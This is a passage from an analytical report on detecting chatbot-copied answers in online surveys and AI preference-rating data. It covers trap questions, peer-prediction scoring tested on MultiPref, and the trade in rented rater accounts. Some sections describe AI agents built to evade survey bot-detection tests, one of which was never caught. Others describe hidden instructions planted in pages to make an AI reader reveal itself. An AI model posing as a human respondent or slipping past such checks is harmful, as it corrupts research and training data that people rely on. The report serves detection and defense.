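The results for the middle group are hard to reconcile with Prolific's audit, which put every platform except Mechanical Turk at 1% or less. Much of the gap may come from people rather than agents, since participants at home can look up answers or paste text. On Qualtrics's panel, 11.8% failed the typing test alone. Failures on the hidden instruction in the multiple-choice question are harder to explain this way. Of the 200 Prolific participants, the instruction caught seven whom the typing test and the shibboleth had missed, compared with one of the 211 people tested in person.

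The researchers also invited experts to build agents that could evade the tests. The tests caught all six agents whose designers didn't know what the tests contained. A seventh designer knew the tests and could practice against them, and that agent was never caught. However, the designer did not try to evade reCAPTCHA. This agent took 22.5 minutes and cost $6.23 to run per survey, while people took 8.2 minutes and earned $1.

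The agent costs about $17 an hour to run, so using it on a survey platform would lose money. Preference rating can pay far better, and a rater who earns more than $17 an hour could use the agent at a profit. Raters also work on the same kind of page for weeks, which gives them more chances to learn where the traps are.

### The dispute over contamination

Westwood and Frederick checked typing speed and pasting on one platform and reported in 2026 that AI contamination of surveys is "real and substantial". Rothschild and colleagues reply that this study and an earlier paper by Westwood lack clear definitions, suitable benchmarks and the materials needed to reproduce them. PNAS, which had published both papers, rejected the reply in May 2026, and Rothschild and colleagues then posted it unchanged.

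Rothschild and colleagues' point about definitions is their strongest, because typing and pasting records can't always distinguish an agent from a person who consulted a chatbot, and the two call for different remedies. They also argue that the reported rate is probably too high, because there is no sign that Westwood and Frederick first used known methods of discouraging AI use. This objection matters less to a buyer who wants to know how many people would use a model if nothing stopped them.

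They also object that Westwood withheld his code and that Westwood and Frederick didn't provide their questionnaire, sampling protocol or analysis. There is an obvious reason not to publish an agent that evades detection, but it doesn't apply to a questionnaire. The same objection applies to Prolific's audit. Westwood told Retraction Watch that nobody can verify its findings because the company hasn't made the checker available to outside researchers. He had declined an invitation to collaborate on the audit and noted that Prolific had a financial stake in the outcome.

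Prolific's stake is considerable. Gordon is an author of both the audit and the reply to Westwood. Prolific's chief executive uses the audit in *The AI agent debate in online research* (Bradley, 2026) to argue that panels like Prolific's cost $8.26 per good respondent while marketplaces cost $74.43. He also promises customers twice the cost of any response in which they find an agent. None of this makes the audit wrong, and the academics who co-wrote it told Retraction Watch that the company had not paid them. But a test of the checker by outsiders would be more useful than a larger test by Prolific.

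Other platforms make similar promises. Leib Litman, a cofounder of CloudResearch, says his company can identify agents with "pretty much 100% accuracy", according to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*. The university researchers' tests still flagged 10.8% of participants on CloudResearch's Connect panel. His claim and the test results could both be right if most of the flagged participants were people using chatbots.

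Claims of contamination also need known human cases for comparison. In *Will online behavioral research follow the fate of online survey research?*, Van der Stigchel, Strauch and colleagues (2026) suspected that several of 39 Prolific participants were bots because their reaction times looked like simulated data. In *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI*, they later accepted that these signs were not enough to show that the participants were bots.

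Tchernichovski and Jacoby (2026), in *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies*, read the university audit as showing that agents are already corrupting survey data. This overstates the result, because nobody confirmed that the participants who failed the audit's tests were agents. The evidence so far suggests that agents are uncommon on the better panels and that people consulting chatbots are a bigger problem there.

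### Traps inside a comparison task

The simplest trap to add to preference rating is a pair in which one answer is plainly terrible. It will catch raters who click at random but not those who use a chatbot, because the chatbot will also choose the better answer. Repeating a comparison to check the rater's consistency has a similar weakness. One such trap for every 20 real ratings would have added about 6,000 ratings to NVIDIA's dataset. Lambert estimates that each label costs a dollar or more, so the traps would have cost at least $6,000.

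Visual illusions would have to appear as separate questions between comparisons, and blind raters couldn't answer them. Reverse shibboleths are also awkward because knowing an obscure fact isn't suspicious. Many raters may use a search engine, and developers hire experts because they know things that most people don't.

A hidden instruction attached to the choice itself is more promising, because it needs no rationale. NVIDIA let raters reject both answers as invalid. A developer who offers this option could show two good answers and hide a sentence telling any model to reject both. Honest raters would rarely reject both, and their labels would still be usable, so the trap would take no extra rater time.

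A click is much weaker evidence than ICML's pairs of phrases, since a rater could reject two good answers by mistake. If an honest rater does so 1% of the time and the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm over 20 traps is 18%, but the chance of three or more is about 0.1%. A developer should wait for several failures before questioning anyone. A hidden instruction to include a certain phrase in the written rationale would give stronger evidence per item, but a strange phrase is much easier to notice in a 30-word rationale than in a long review.

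The developer also has to decide whether raters can select the hidden text. Rilla and colleagues recommend making it unselectable so that no honest person copies it by accident, but the trap then fails to catch a rater who copies both answers into a chatbot. If the text can be selected, it is copied along with the answers, and an honest rater who copies some code to test it may find a strange sentence in the middle. Neither version catches someone who gives a chatbot a screenshot.

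Screen readers might read the hidden sentence aloud to blind raters, who could then be the most likely to obey it. A developer can mark the sentence so that screen readers skip it, but some agents read pages the way screen readers do and would probably skip it too. Testing the page with several browsers and reading aids would prevent some of these mistakes.

CAPTCHAs work with any kind of question, including those answered by clicking a label. But reCAPTCHA v3 would flag 63 of 900 honest raters at the cutoff used in Prolific's test. It also relies on their past activity, which is more intrusive than a trap question. Rilla and colleagues warn that repeated checks can drive people away.

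Attention checks can distort the rater pool too. NORC cites research warning that strict exclusion rules may bias results by removing groups prone to lapses of attention. Preference data would then lack those groups' views on which answers are better. Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2026), in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, add that people who are repeatedly misclassified may lose trust in researchers and put in less effort. A rater who has lost pay over a trap question may well start looking for traps instead of reading the answers.

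## Finding copied labels when there is no text: a test on 10,461 preference comparisons

A rater can photograph two answers, ask a chatbot on a phone which is better, and click the one it picks. Page logs, text detectors and hidden instructions are then of little use, so the developer can only look for signs of copying in the labels themselves.

Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025) developed a way to look for copying in the labels themselves. They tested it on MultiPref, a public dataset of 10,461 preference comparisons, by replacing some raters with simulated cheaters. Their paper, *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, appeared at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, with "LLM-Contaminated" replacing "LLM-corrupted" in the title.

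### Why a single choice reveals so little

A choice between two answers carries at most one bit of information, and a rating on a six-step scale like NVIDIA's carries at most 2.6 bits. A chatbot's "Response 1" is identical to a person's, so no one can tell from a single label whether it was copied. Detecting copying requires looking for patterns across many labels from the same rater.

Most preference comparisons have no agreed right answer, so it is hard to find copied labels by looking for mistakes. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that raters disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of MultiPref's comparisons, excluding those where everyone's preference was slight or tied. The figure was 24% in an earlier NVIDIA dataset. The researchers read a sample of the disagreements and traced more than three quarters of them to causes such as length, complexity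 or a vague prompt. For example, one user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift and received answers of 356 and 53 words, either of which a rater could reasonably prefer. Errors in the answers played a part in only 14% of the sampled MultiPref disagreements.

Raters still disagree when they take longer. In *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI had professionals compare pieces of work from their own fields, such as reports and spreadsheets. They took 109 minutes on average the first time they graded a task, but agreed with each other only 71% of the time. Checking a rater's labels against an expert's is therefore a weak test, as Liu and colleagues argue, because the two may have different preferences.

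### How agreement checks can favor the copier

Developers often check raters against each other instead. Suppose 70% of people prefer answer A to answer B. An honest rater agrees with a randomly chosen colleague if both prefer A or both prefer B, which happens 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time. A rater who copies a chatbot that picks A agrees with the colleague 70% of the time. The copier scores higher on this check whenever the chatbot picks the popular answer more often than a typical person does.

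A language model sometimes agrees with human raters at least as often as they agree with each other. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people judged which of two arguments was more persuasive. Any two of them agreed 56% of the time, while a language model matched the majority's choice 72% of the time. These figures aren't directly comparable, because a majority vote averages out individual quirks, as *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) warns about a similar result of its own. *STATe-of-Thoughts* also made a fairer comparison, replacing one person at a time with the model. In 84.1% of these comparisons, the model agreed with the remaining people as often as the removed person had, or more often.

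The advantage isn't universal. In *GDPval*, OpenAI's automated grader agreed with the professionals 66% of the time, five percentage points less than they agreed with each other. A rater who copied the grader's labels would therefore agree with the professionals slightly less often than an honest expert would, but identifying a copier from such a small gap would take a great many labels.

Models also often agree with each other. In *MindTailor* (2026), three models compared emotional-support answers, and each pair of models picked the same winner in 82 to 91% of cases where neither called a tie. Raters who copy from different chatbots may therefore support each other's labels, so a filter like NVIDIA's could favor them.

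Agreement is an even worse guide where raters apply a written rule. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, labeled political texts themselves and gave the same instructions to 13 models and 165 crowdworkers. All but the oldest model agreed with the three researchers about as well as the researchers agreed with each other, and the crowdworkers agreed with the researchers less. An agreement check would have ranked a crowdworker who copied from a good model above one who did the work. The task was yes-or-no classification, such as whether a text was about taxes, which is closer to applying a company's policy than to expressing a preference.

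### Peer prediction

Economists have studied how to reward honest answers when nobody can check them. In peer prediction, which Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser introduced in 2005, a rater's score depends on how well their answer predicts the answer of a randomly chosen peer. If raters start with the same beliefs and expect each other to be honest, each does best by being honest too. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) describes the main weakness, which is that raters who all give uninformative answers can sometimes earn at least as much as honest raters.

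A 2016 version called correlated agreement deals with the simplest of these strategies. It gives raters credit for agreeing on the same question and subtracts credit for agreeing across different questions. Suppose 5% of messages are toxic and a lazy rater marks every message "not toxic". The rater agrees with careful colleagues about 95% of the time, but would agree just as often if someone shuffled the colleagues' answers between messages, so the rater's score is zero.

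Ordinary peer prediction doesn't stop someone who copies from a chatbot, because a chatbot's answers depend on the question. On MultiPref, GPT-4's labels were more informative about people's labels than one expert's were about another's, so the method could rate a GPT-4 copier above an honest expert.

### Subtracting what a chatbot already knows

In Zhang and colleagues' method, the developer also asks a chatbot to label each comparison. The method then scores raters separately on the comparisons the chatbot labeled A and on those it labeled B, so that a rater gets no credit for information the developer could have got from the chatbot.

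It first works out which pairs of labels count as agreement. For labels h and l, and for comparisons where Z = k, it calculates:

Δ(h, l, k) = P(one rater says h and another says l | Z = k) − P(a rater says h | Z = k) × P(a rater says l | Z = k)

The first term is how often the two labels occur together on the same comparison. The second is how often they would occur together if the two raters were rating different comparisons with the same Z. The pair of labels counts as agreement and scores 1 if Δ is positive, and scores 0 otherwise. On a five-point scale, "A is slightly better" and "A is clearly better" might count as agreement, depending on the data.

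To score a rater on one comparison, the method picks a random colleague who judged the same comparison and checks whether their labels agree. It then checks the rater's original label against that colleague's label on a different comparison with the same Z, and subtracts this second result from the first. It averages these differences for each value of Z, and weights each average by how common that value is.

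Suppose that on comparisons where Z = A, two honest raters both choose A 50% of the time, both choose B 20% of the time, and disagree the other 30%. If each rater chooses A in half of the disagreements, each chooses A 65% of the time overall and B 35%.

| Labels where Z = A | On the same comparison | Across different comparisons | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both A | 50% | 42.25% | +7.75 points |
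| Both B | 20% | 12.25% | +7.75 points |
| One of each | 30% | 45.5% | −15.5 points |

Matching labels count as agreement because their differences are positive. An honest rater's label matches a colleague's 70% of the time on the same comparison and 54.5% of the time on different comparisons, so the expected score is 0.70 − 0.545 = 0.155.

A rater who copies the chatbot always chooses A on these comparisons. The colleague chooses A 65% of the time, whether the two are labeling the same comparison or different ones, so the copier's score is 0.65 − 0.65 = 0. Someone clicking at random also scores zero. A rater who copies a random half of their labels scores about 0.08, so they are harder to find.

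Subtracting the chatbot's information can keep copiers from outscoring honest raters. Suppose Z is equally likely to be A or B, and people behave the same way in both cases with the letters swapped. Under ordinary correlated agreement, an honest rater would score 0.20 and a copier 0.15 when paired with honest colleagues. Two copiers who used the same chatbot would always agree and score 0.50. If more than one rater in eight copied, copiers would score higher on average than honest raters. When the score accounts for the chatbot's labels, copiers score zero with anyone and honest raters stay above zero, though each copier among their colleagues lowers their scores.

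Simply flagging raters who often match the chatbot would also flag honest people who share most of its preferences. The method can recognize these people. For example, a rater might choose B on only one in ten of the comparisons where Z = A, and the rater's colleagues might choose B every time the rater does. The rater would score 0.13, almost as much as a typical honest rater, despite matching the chatbot on 90% of those comparisons.

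The method needs many labels from each rater. In the example, a score based on 180 labels has a standard error of about 0.05 from chance alone if each label is compared with one colleague's. A randomly chosen honest rater would then outscore a randomly chosen copier almost 99% of the time. After 20 labels that falls to about 77%, so a developer couldn't use the score to screen new raters in their first hour. Comparing each label with those of every available colleague would reduce the noise somewhat.

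### When honest work scores highest

Copiers score exactly zero in the example because their chatbot always gives the same label as the developer's. In practice, a model may answer the same question differently on different runs, so copied labels can contain some information that Z lacks.

Suppose a copier's chatbot picks B on 10% of the comparisons where Z = A, and these are close calls on which half of people also pick B. The copier then agrees with colleagues 65% of the time on the same comparisons and 62% of the time across different ones, for a score of 0.03, which is still well below 0.155.

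Zhang and colleagues measure the information two sets of labels share, beyond what is in Z, by adding up the absolute values of Δ:

I(U; V | Z) = Σₖ P(Z = k) × Σₕ,ₗ |Δ(h, l, k)|

Here U and V are the labels from two raters. In the example, this gives 0.31 for the honest raters, twice their score of 0.155, because the negative values also count.

They prove that honest work earns the highest score if:

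I(honest; honest | Z) > max[I(copied; copied | Z), I(copied; honest | Z)]

The proof assumes that two honest raters share more information beyond Z than two copiers do, and more than a copier shares with an honest rater. It also assumes that the method has correctly identified which pairs of labels count as agreement. The proof covers raters who do honest work on some comparisons and copy or click at random on the rest. It doesn't cover someone who copies only on long or difficult comparisons, because it assumes that raters choose at random which ones to copy.

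Protecting against every possible strategy requires stronger assumptions. Once the developer knows Z, a copied label must add almost no information about the true answer, and two copied labels must be almost independent given the true answer and Z. The paper's theory assumes that a true answer exists, which fits poorly with comparisons of necklaces or poems, although the calculation doesn't use one.

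### The test on MultiPref

Miranda and colleagues released MultiPref in 2024. Its prompts come mostly from real users and its answers from six models. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), the dataset has 5,323 distinct prompts and 227 raters. Two ordinary crowdworkers and two experts, all recruited through Prolific, judged each comparison. Experts were people with a graduate degree in a relevant field. Raters gave an overall preference on a five-point scale with a tie in the middle, and separately judged qualities such as helpfulness and truthfulness. Zhang and colleagues used only the overall preference, with about 180 labels per rater.

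MultiPref suits this test because it includes each rater's labels separately. Many public preference datasets can't be used with this method because they contain only combined labels or labels from one person per conversation.

Nobody knows which MultiPref raters used a chatbot, so the researchers treated all the original labels as honest and replaced some raters with simulated cheaters. Of all the raters, 0 to 20% copied a language model on every comparison, another 0 to 20% chose labels at random in proportion to how common each label was, and a further 0 to 20% gave the most common label 90% of the time and a random one otherwise. The developer's labels came from a separate run of the same model that the first group copied.

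They compared their method with four others. Output agreement counts how often a rater agrees with other raters, and correlated agreement is the 2016 method. Conditioned agreement counts only agreements on a label that differs from the chatbot's. The EM algorithm, from 1979, estimates the true answer to each question from the raters' labels, uses those answers to estimate each rater's reliability, and repeats both steps until the estimates stabilize.

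The table shows each method's AUC, averaged over different mixes of cheaters. AUC (also called AUROC, as used for text detectors) is here how often a random original rater scores higher than a random cheater of any kind.

| Model copied | Output agreement | Correlated agreement | Conditioned agreement | EM | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
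| Mistral 7B | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Phi-3.5 mini | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.93 |

The new method was much better than the others at finding cheaters when some of them copied GPT-4. It was also more dependable, with a 10th-percentile AUC of 0.77 across those runs, compared with 0.40 to 0.45 for the older methods. An AUC below 0.5 means the cheaters tended to outscore the real raters.

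With the four weaker models, EM was as good or slightly better. Those models probably disagreed with people often enough to stand out as unreliable. GPT-4's labels were closer to people's, so a group of GPT-4 copiers could pull EM's estimates of the true answers toward their own and then look reliable. The GPT-4 row is more relevant to developers, because today's raters have access to far better models than the other four.

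The advantage was much smaller on other kinds of labels. The researchers ran the same test on social media comments that Mechanical Turk workers had marked as hateful, offensive or toxic. When the copied labels came from GPT-4, the new method's AUC was between 0.85 and 0.94, only 0.01 or 0.02 above the best older method.

An AUC of 0.85 is still too low to justify accusing anyone. If the scores of honest raters and cheaters formed bell curves of equal width, a cutoff that wrongly flagged 5% of honest raters would catch about 43% of cheaters. With 100 cheaters among 1,000 raters, the method would flag 43 cheaters and 45 honest raters. At an AUC of 0.70, it would catch only 18 cheaters while still flagging 45 honest raters.

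Some real MultiPref raters scored below the average simulated cheater. Zhang and colleagues suggest these raters may have had harder comparisons or may have been cheating too. Cheating is plausible given the rates of model use that other studies have found on Prolific. If these raters were cheating, some of the apparent false alarms were correct and the AUC underestimates how well the method works.

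Developers already use scores of this kind. *RE-PO* (2025) estimated the reliability of each MultiPref rater with an EM-style procedure and used the estimates when training chatbots, which then did better on a standard test. A language model graded that test, so the improvement doesn't show that the raters with high reliability scores were honest. If some raters had copied a good model, the procedure might have given their labels extra weight.

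### Which assumptions failed

The strong assumptions failed on every dataset. Even when the copied labels and the developer's labels came from the same model, the copied labels still contained more information about people's labels than random clicking would. The remaining correlation was often much larger when the copier and the developer used different models.

The weaker condition held in nearly every case but failed for GPT-4 on MultiPref. After accounting for the developer's own GPT-4 labels, two sets of GPT-4 labels shared 0.256 on the information measure, compared with 0.225 for two people's labels. This could happen if the developer's run gives an unusual verdict on some comparisons while both copiers' runs give GPT-4's usual one. The copiers then agree with each other in a way that Z doesn't predict.

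The test still worked because at most a fifth of the raters copied GPT-4, so copiers were mostly paired with real people, and those pairs scored lower than pairs of real people. If copying became very common, copiers would mostly be paired with each other and could outscore the people doing the work. The method is therefore least reliable when copying is widespread, which is when a developer would most need it. Labeling each comparison with the chatbot several times might reduce the problem, since averaging the runs would give a better estimate of the chatbot's usual label.

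The method also doesn't cover raters who form their own view and then combine it with a chatbot's. Zhang and colleagues give an example where raters choose one answer only if they and their chatbot both prefer it, and otherwise choose the other. With one choice of numbers, two honest raters would each score 0.28, and two who combined their views this way would each score 0.32.

Zhang and colleagues consider this strategy unrealistic because it takes more effort than honest work. It is unrealistic as deliberate cheating, but raters could blend their views with a chatbot's without meaning to cheat. In the *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* experiment, people who saw a model's suggestions moved their labels toward them. A conscientious rater who asks a chatbot for a second opinion may do the same, and the proof doesn't guarantee that such a rater will score lower than someone who works alone.

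### Unknown chatbots and prompts

The simulation used the same model and prompt to produce the developer's labels and the copied ones, which made the copying easier to detect. In practice, raters may use any of several chatbots and phrase the question however they like.

When the developer doesn't know which chatbot a rater may have copied, Zhang and colleagues suggest labeling the comparisons with each likely chatbot, scoring the rater against each set of labels, and keeping the lowest score. An honest rater should score reasonably well against every set, while a copier should score badly against labels from the chatbot they used. This method gave the most dependable results in a test where cheaters used either of two models and the developer had labels from both. A longer list of models would probably lower honest raters' scores too, because the lowest of many noisy scores is usually low.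 A rater who uses a chatbot that nobody else uses is less of a problem, since EM can often identify them as an outlier.

Differences in prompts may be harder to deal with. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) had three recent open-weight models judge a sample of MultiPref comparisons and found that they reversed their verdict in 24 to 45% of cases when the two answers swapped places. One of the models gave the same label just 47% of the time when Jha changed only the format of its reply. These models are much smaller than the leading chatbots, which may be more consistent. But if a rater pastes the answers in the opposite order or asks for a one-word reply, the developer's labels may match the copied ones poorly.

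Showing every rater the answers in the same order would make copied labels more alike and easier to find. It would also bias the labels if people tend to favor the answer they read first.

### Better models

GPT-4 was the strongest model in the test, and models have improved greatly since. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the method could reward the wrong things if models become much better than people at the task. For preferences, a more immediate danger is that a chatbot will predict what most people prefer so well that human labels add little to its own.

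Suppose a chatbot always picked the more popular answer, and that on the comparisons where it picked A, the share of people who preferred A was spread evenly between 50 and 100%. Copiers would still score zero, but honest raters would score about 0.04, down from 0.155 in the earlier example. The developer would need roughly 14 times as many labels from each rater to tell the two groups apart as well as in that example.

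Recent evidence on how close models are to this is mixed. When Jha's three models gave the same verdict whichever response came first, they matched the ordinary raters' majority label 47 to 54% of the time and the experts' 43 to 47% of the time. Agreement that low leaves plenty for people to add. However, each group had only two raters per comparison, and the two experts disagreed 50.1% of the time, so a tie-breaking rule often decided the "majority". Larger models may also do better.

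Nakamura and colleagues give more reason for concern where raters follow detailed rules. The models they tested had trouble with the same texts as people. In the tasks where people agreed most, models matched one researcher's label 89% of the time when the other two researchers agreed, and 66% of the time when they didn't. When the researchers wrote clearer instructions for one task, agreement rose from 0.27 to 0.64 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and several models came close to that level. Clearer guidelines improve data quality, but they also make it easier for a chatbot to give the labels that careful people would.

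As AI becomes more accurate, persuading people to do the work themselves takes ever larger bonuses for accuracy, according to research that *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) builds on.

Models differ from people in at least one way that could help detect copied labels. In *Diverging Preferences*, a model acting as judge picked a winner in 73.8% of the comparisons where people disagreed and 73.1% of those where they agreed. A rater who picks a winner equally often in both kinds might be copying, though some people are just decisive. Copying also removes evidence of disagreement, and a developer might want that evidence if its chatbot is supposed to serve users with different preferences.

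### What it costs and who scores badly

The method needs no keystrokes, documents or extra answers from raters, and a developer can apply it to data it already has, as long as the data show who gave each label. At Lambert's estimate of less than a cent per model label, labeling all of MultiPref with one chatbot would cost under $105. The method beat ordinary correlated agreement in nearly every case the researchers tried when the chatbot labeled only half the comparisons, and sometimes when it labeled only a fifth.

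Overlapping labels can cost much more. The method can score a rater only on comparisons that someone else has also judged. MultiPref and NVIDIA's dataset already had this overlap, but a developer that normally buys one label per comparison would have to buy a second label for many of them, at a dollar or more each.

The method can also penalize honest people with unusual preferences. It uses everyone's labels to estimate what counts as agreement, and it assumes that raters are alike. A rater whose preferences are unrelated to their colleagues' scores zero, like a copier. A rater who prefers short answers when most people prefer long ones could score below zero. Such people may not be rare, since *Diverging Preferences* found that length played a part in 38% of the MultiPref disagreements it sampled. If a developer removed everyone with a low score, the remaining data would overstate how much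 people agree.

Scoring raters only against colleagues with a similar background would help some of them, because experts and ordinary raters, for example, sometimes have systematically different preferences. But smaller groups provide fewer overlapping labels, and copiers are hardest to find in a group where many people use the same chatbot.

Asking raters with low scores for a short rationale would help separate unusual taste from copying. Zhang and colleagues have a preliminary version of their method for text, which they tested on reviews of 500 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. GPT-4 recorded whether each review praised, criticized or ignored each of 19 aspects of the paper, such as its novelty or experiments. The method then removed whatever the review had in common with one written by a model and compared the rest with other people's reviews. This found simulated cheaters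 more reliably than comparing the reviews directly.

This version is based on the opinions in a text, not its style, so it should in principle be fairer than a text detector to a rater who used a chatbot only to correct their English. It would be harder to apply to short rationales, which may contain only one or two reasons for a choice.

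## Identity checks and the trade in annotation accounts

Scoring raters against each other assumes that each account belongs to a different person. Someone who runs two accounts can give the same label from both, and the accounts will score well because they agree in ways that no chatbot predicts. Platforms check identity partly to prevent this. A good check establishes that a real person opened the account and doesn't already have another one, but not who uses it afterwards or whether that person is asking a chatbot.

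When Stanford Graduate School of Business described Prolific, the platform had about 200,000 active users and promised that it had vetted them all. About a third of the participants surveyed on Prolific admitted getting help from AI, though presumably nearly all of them were who they said they were.

### What each layer can catch

Identity checks usually start by matching a document to a face. CloudResearch requires people who join its Connect panel to provide a government ID and a selfie, and compares the two. The company concedes that an AI agent could get past this with a stolen identity or a compromised account, but argues that doing so at scale would be hard. It may not be very expensive, since Fadilpašić (2026), in *Web fraud enters a new age*, reports that criminals sell complete synthetic identities that can pass such checks for as little as $200.

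People who rent out their own accounts don't need a fake identity, because they can pass the check with their own passport and face and then hand over the password. Repeating the face check during the work makes this harder. If a platform asks for a new selfie in one session out of ten, and an absent owner misses half of these requests, there is a 92% chance that the owner will miss at least one over 50 sessions. If honest raters fail 2% of requests because of poor light or a broken camera, almost 10% of them will also fail at least one over the same period, so platforms shouldn't close an account after a single failure.

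An account owner who keeps half the earnings also has a good reason to respond quickly to a selfie check. If the platform accepts a selfie from a phone, the owner can take it in Toronto while somebody else works in Nairobi. Requiring the selfie to be taken on the device used for the work would prevent this, at least until the renter learns to fake the camera feed.

Platforms can use payment details to identify a person who collects the earnings of many accounts in one wallet. These details are of little use for detecting a rented account, because the platform pays the rightful owner, who privately passes on a share to the renter.

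A worker's network address shows roughly where they are. Many people hide their address with a virtual private network (VPN), but VPN companies use well-known addresses that platforms can block. A residential proxy instead sends traffic through an ordinary home connection, so a worker in Kenya appears to be in Spain. Platforms can also compare devices, since 40 accounts run from the same laptop tend to share browser settings and other technical details.

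The last check is account history. Research Live's *The right safeguards can protect public opinion polls from AI pollution*, an opinion piece favorable to the platforms, points out that participants build up records over months or years that a new automated account would lack. But anyone who buys or rents an account also gets its history. In the drone survey, every Mechanical Turk participant had an approval rate above 98% on at least 100 tasks, yet the researchers suspected more than four fifths of the unrestricted group of using a model.

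### Buying and renting Outlier accounts

Scale AI, which supplied NVIDIA's English-language raters, owns the platform Outlier. Outlier pays people according to where they live, so an American or European account is worth more than an Indian one. For AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers*, two reporters went undercover among people who trade these accounts on Facebook and WhatsApp. They also found accounts with other companies, including Prolific, for sale.

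In one test, a reporter with Spanish residency met "Felix", who had a Kenyan phone number and wanted to open an Outlier account in the reporter's name. Felix signed up through a Spanish residential proxy, and the verification code arrived on the reporter's phone. The reporters stopped when Outlier asked for a photo ID, so they don't know whether it would have approved the account. But the plan relied on a real resident uploading real documents, so a document check would have found little wrong. Felix said he obtained ten accounts a day this way, but nobody has verified his claim.

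The reporters also tried to buy an account that supposedly paid $35 an hour. The seller asked for $70, then $30 for a browser extension, then another $50, and never delivered anything. Some of the advertisements are evidently scams, so their number is a poor guide to how many accounts are traded. Had the account been real, the buyer would have earned back the $150 in under five hours, so a ban does little to deter someone who can buy a replacement at that price.

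The reporters also advertised for people to work on Outlier accounts for 40% of the earnings. Six people in Kenya replied. One showed them a Canadian account and said its owner gave him 50%. Another had pictures of an Italian account and the address of the proxy he used. The sample is small, but it is direct evidence that people offer to do AI training work under someone else's name.

American accounts are attractive because someone working on one could earn several times as much as a worker in India, even after giving up 60% of the pay. In Nieman Lab's *Meet the journalists training AI models for Meta and OpenAI* (2025), journalists in the United States said they earned between $17 and $35 an hour on Outlier, and 40% of that is $6.80 to $14. According to AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, an Outlier worker in India earned about $20 to $30 for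 roughly 15 hours of comparing pairs of AI answers, or at most $2 an hour. The worker said that Outlier then suspended the account and paid nothing.

Outlier does catch some of this. One of the Kenyans, who said he managed a team, complained that it had blocked 40 of his accounts for reasons he couldn't work out. He was sure the proxies weren't the problem, so Outlier may have been comparing devices or behavior. The company told AlgorithmWatch that all contributors must pass identity verification and that it also uses "real-time behavioral signals". It didn't directly answer when asked whether it could be certain that the people who signed up were the ones doing the work.

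Excluding whole countries probably increases demand for borrowed accounts. Remotasks, Outlier's sister platform, left Kenya in March 2024, and many experienced workers there had no legitimate way to continue. Its parent company told AFP that it had closed accounts because the workers had broken its rules.

### People who looked like bots

*The Bots Ruining Social Science Are Not Bots at All* (Jaffe, Moss and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies over five years and concludes that most of the bad data in Mechanical Turk surveys came from fraudulent users outside the United States. Researchers had worried for years that bots were filling in these surveys.

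According to the Association for Psychological Science, the team showed Mechanical Turk workers whose past answers had been poor pictures of objects with different names in American and Indian English, such as eggplant, which Indians call brinjal. Of these workers, 96% used the Indian names. The team also held video interviews with people whose answers looked automated, and found Facebook posts in which people bought and sold Mechanical Turk worker IDs.

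The 96% applies only to workers with a record of bad data. Vocabulary shows where someone learned English rather than where they are now, so the interviews and Facebook posts are stronger evidence of location. One of the researchers, Leib Litman, is from CloudResearch, which sells protection against this kind of fraud, but several independent kinds of evidence support the finding. The test is probably less effective now than when the studies ended in 2023, because a worker can show the picture to a chatbot, which will identify it as an eggplant.

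The related network addresses in the drone survey may have a similar explanation. Xu and Malkin accepted only people in the United States, yet 20 people in the unrestricted Mechanical Turk group (40.8%) had addresses that shared the first three of their four numbers. At most 256 addresses can have the same first three numbers. No Prolific participants had such addresses. The 20 people may have been working together or may have been strangers using the same proxy service.

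Of the 49 people in the group, 41 were suspected of using a model, so at least 12 of the 20 with related addresses must have been among them. With so many suspects, a large overlap was inevitable, so the survey can't show whether those 20 used models more than the others did.

### Why borrowed accounts and chatbots go together

There is good reason to expect a connection between false identities and chatbot use, since a person who falsely claims to be a native speaker or a chemist may get tasks that a chatbot can do but they can't do well.

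Moss writes in *AI and the Future of Survey Fraud* that, before ChatGPT, open-ended questions often exposed people in click farms (businesses that fill in surveys for money) because their English was limited and their answers were short or meaningless. With a chatbot, the same people could write fluent, relevant answers. Moss's employer, CloudResearch, sells detection tools, but the account fits what happened at Scale AI.

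Scale AI ran a project called "Bulba Experts" to train Google's AI. According to internal documents that Inc. magazine obtained, contributors submitted large amounts of bad work between March 2023 and April 2024, including gibberish and "GPT-generated thought processes". Landymore summarizes the Inc. report in *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*. A former manager said nobody verified the degrees that clients required, and contributors often weren't native English speakers. Some people used a VPN to return after Scale AI removed them. Memos and guidelines called for rejecting or removing contributors from countries including Egypt, Pakistan, Kenya and Venezuela. Scale AI called the story inaccurate and said it had removed spam before anything reached customers.

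People often made false claims about themselves before chatbots existed. *Frustration and ennui among Amazon MTurk workers* cites research which found that between 24% and 83% of respondents were probably impostors in studies open only to people with a particular trait. A passport check confirms only details such as a name and date of birth, so it would not catch a rater who lies about having a chemistry degree.

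Fear of losing the account is another incentive, and may well lead workers to use a chatbot when a task is too hard for them. The Kenyan who had worked on the Canadian account told AlgorithmWatch that Outlier suspended people for submitting poor work, and that good work was the way to avoid suspension.

AlgorithmWatch didn't report that any of these workers used a language model. Several offered skills in mathematics or science, and some may have been better qualified than the account's owner. If a Kenyan mathematician checks a proof under a Canadian's name, the developer gets a sound judgment but records the wrong country. That error matters much more when the developer wants to know which answer Canadians prefer. Account fraud is therefore a reason to look more closely at someone's labels, but it is poor evidence that a model made them.

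### The effect on data, and the price

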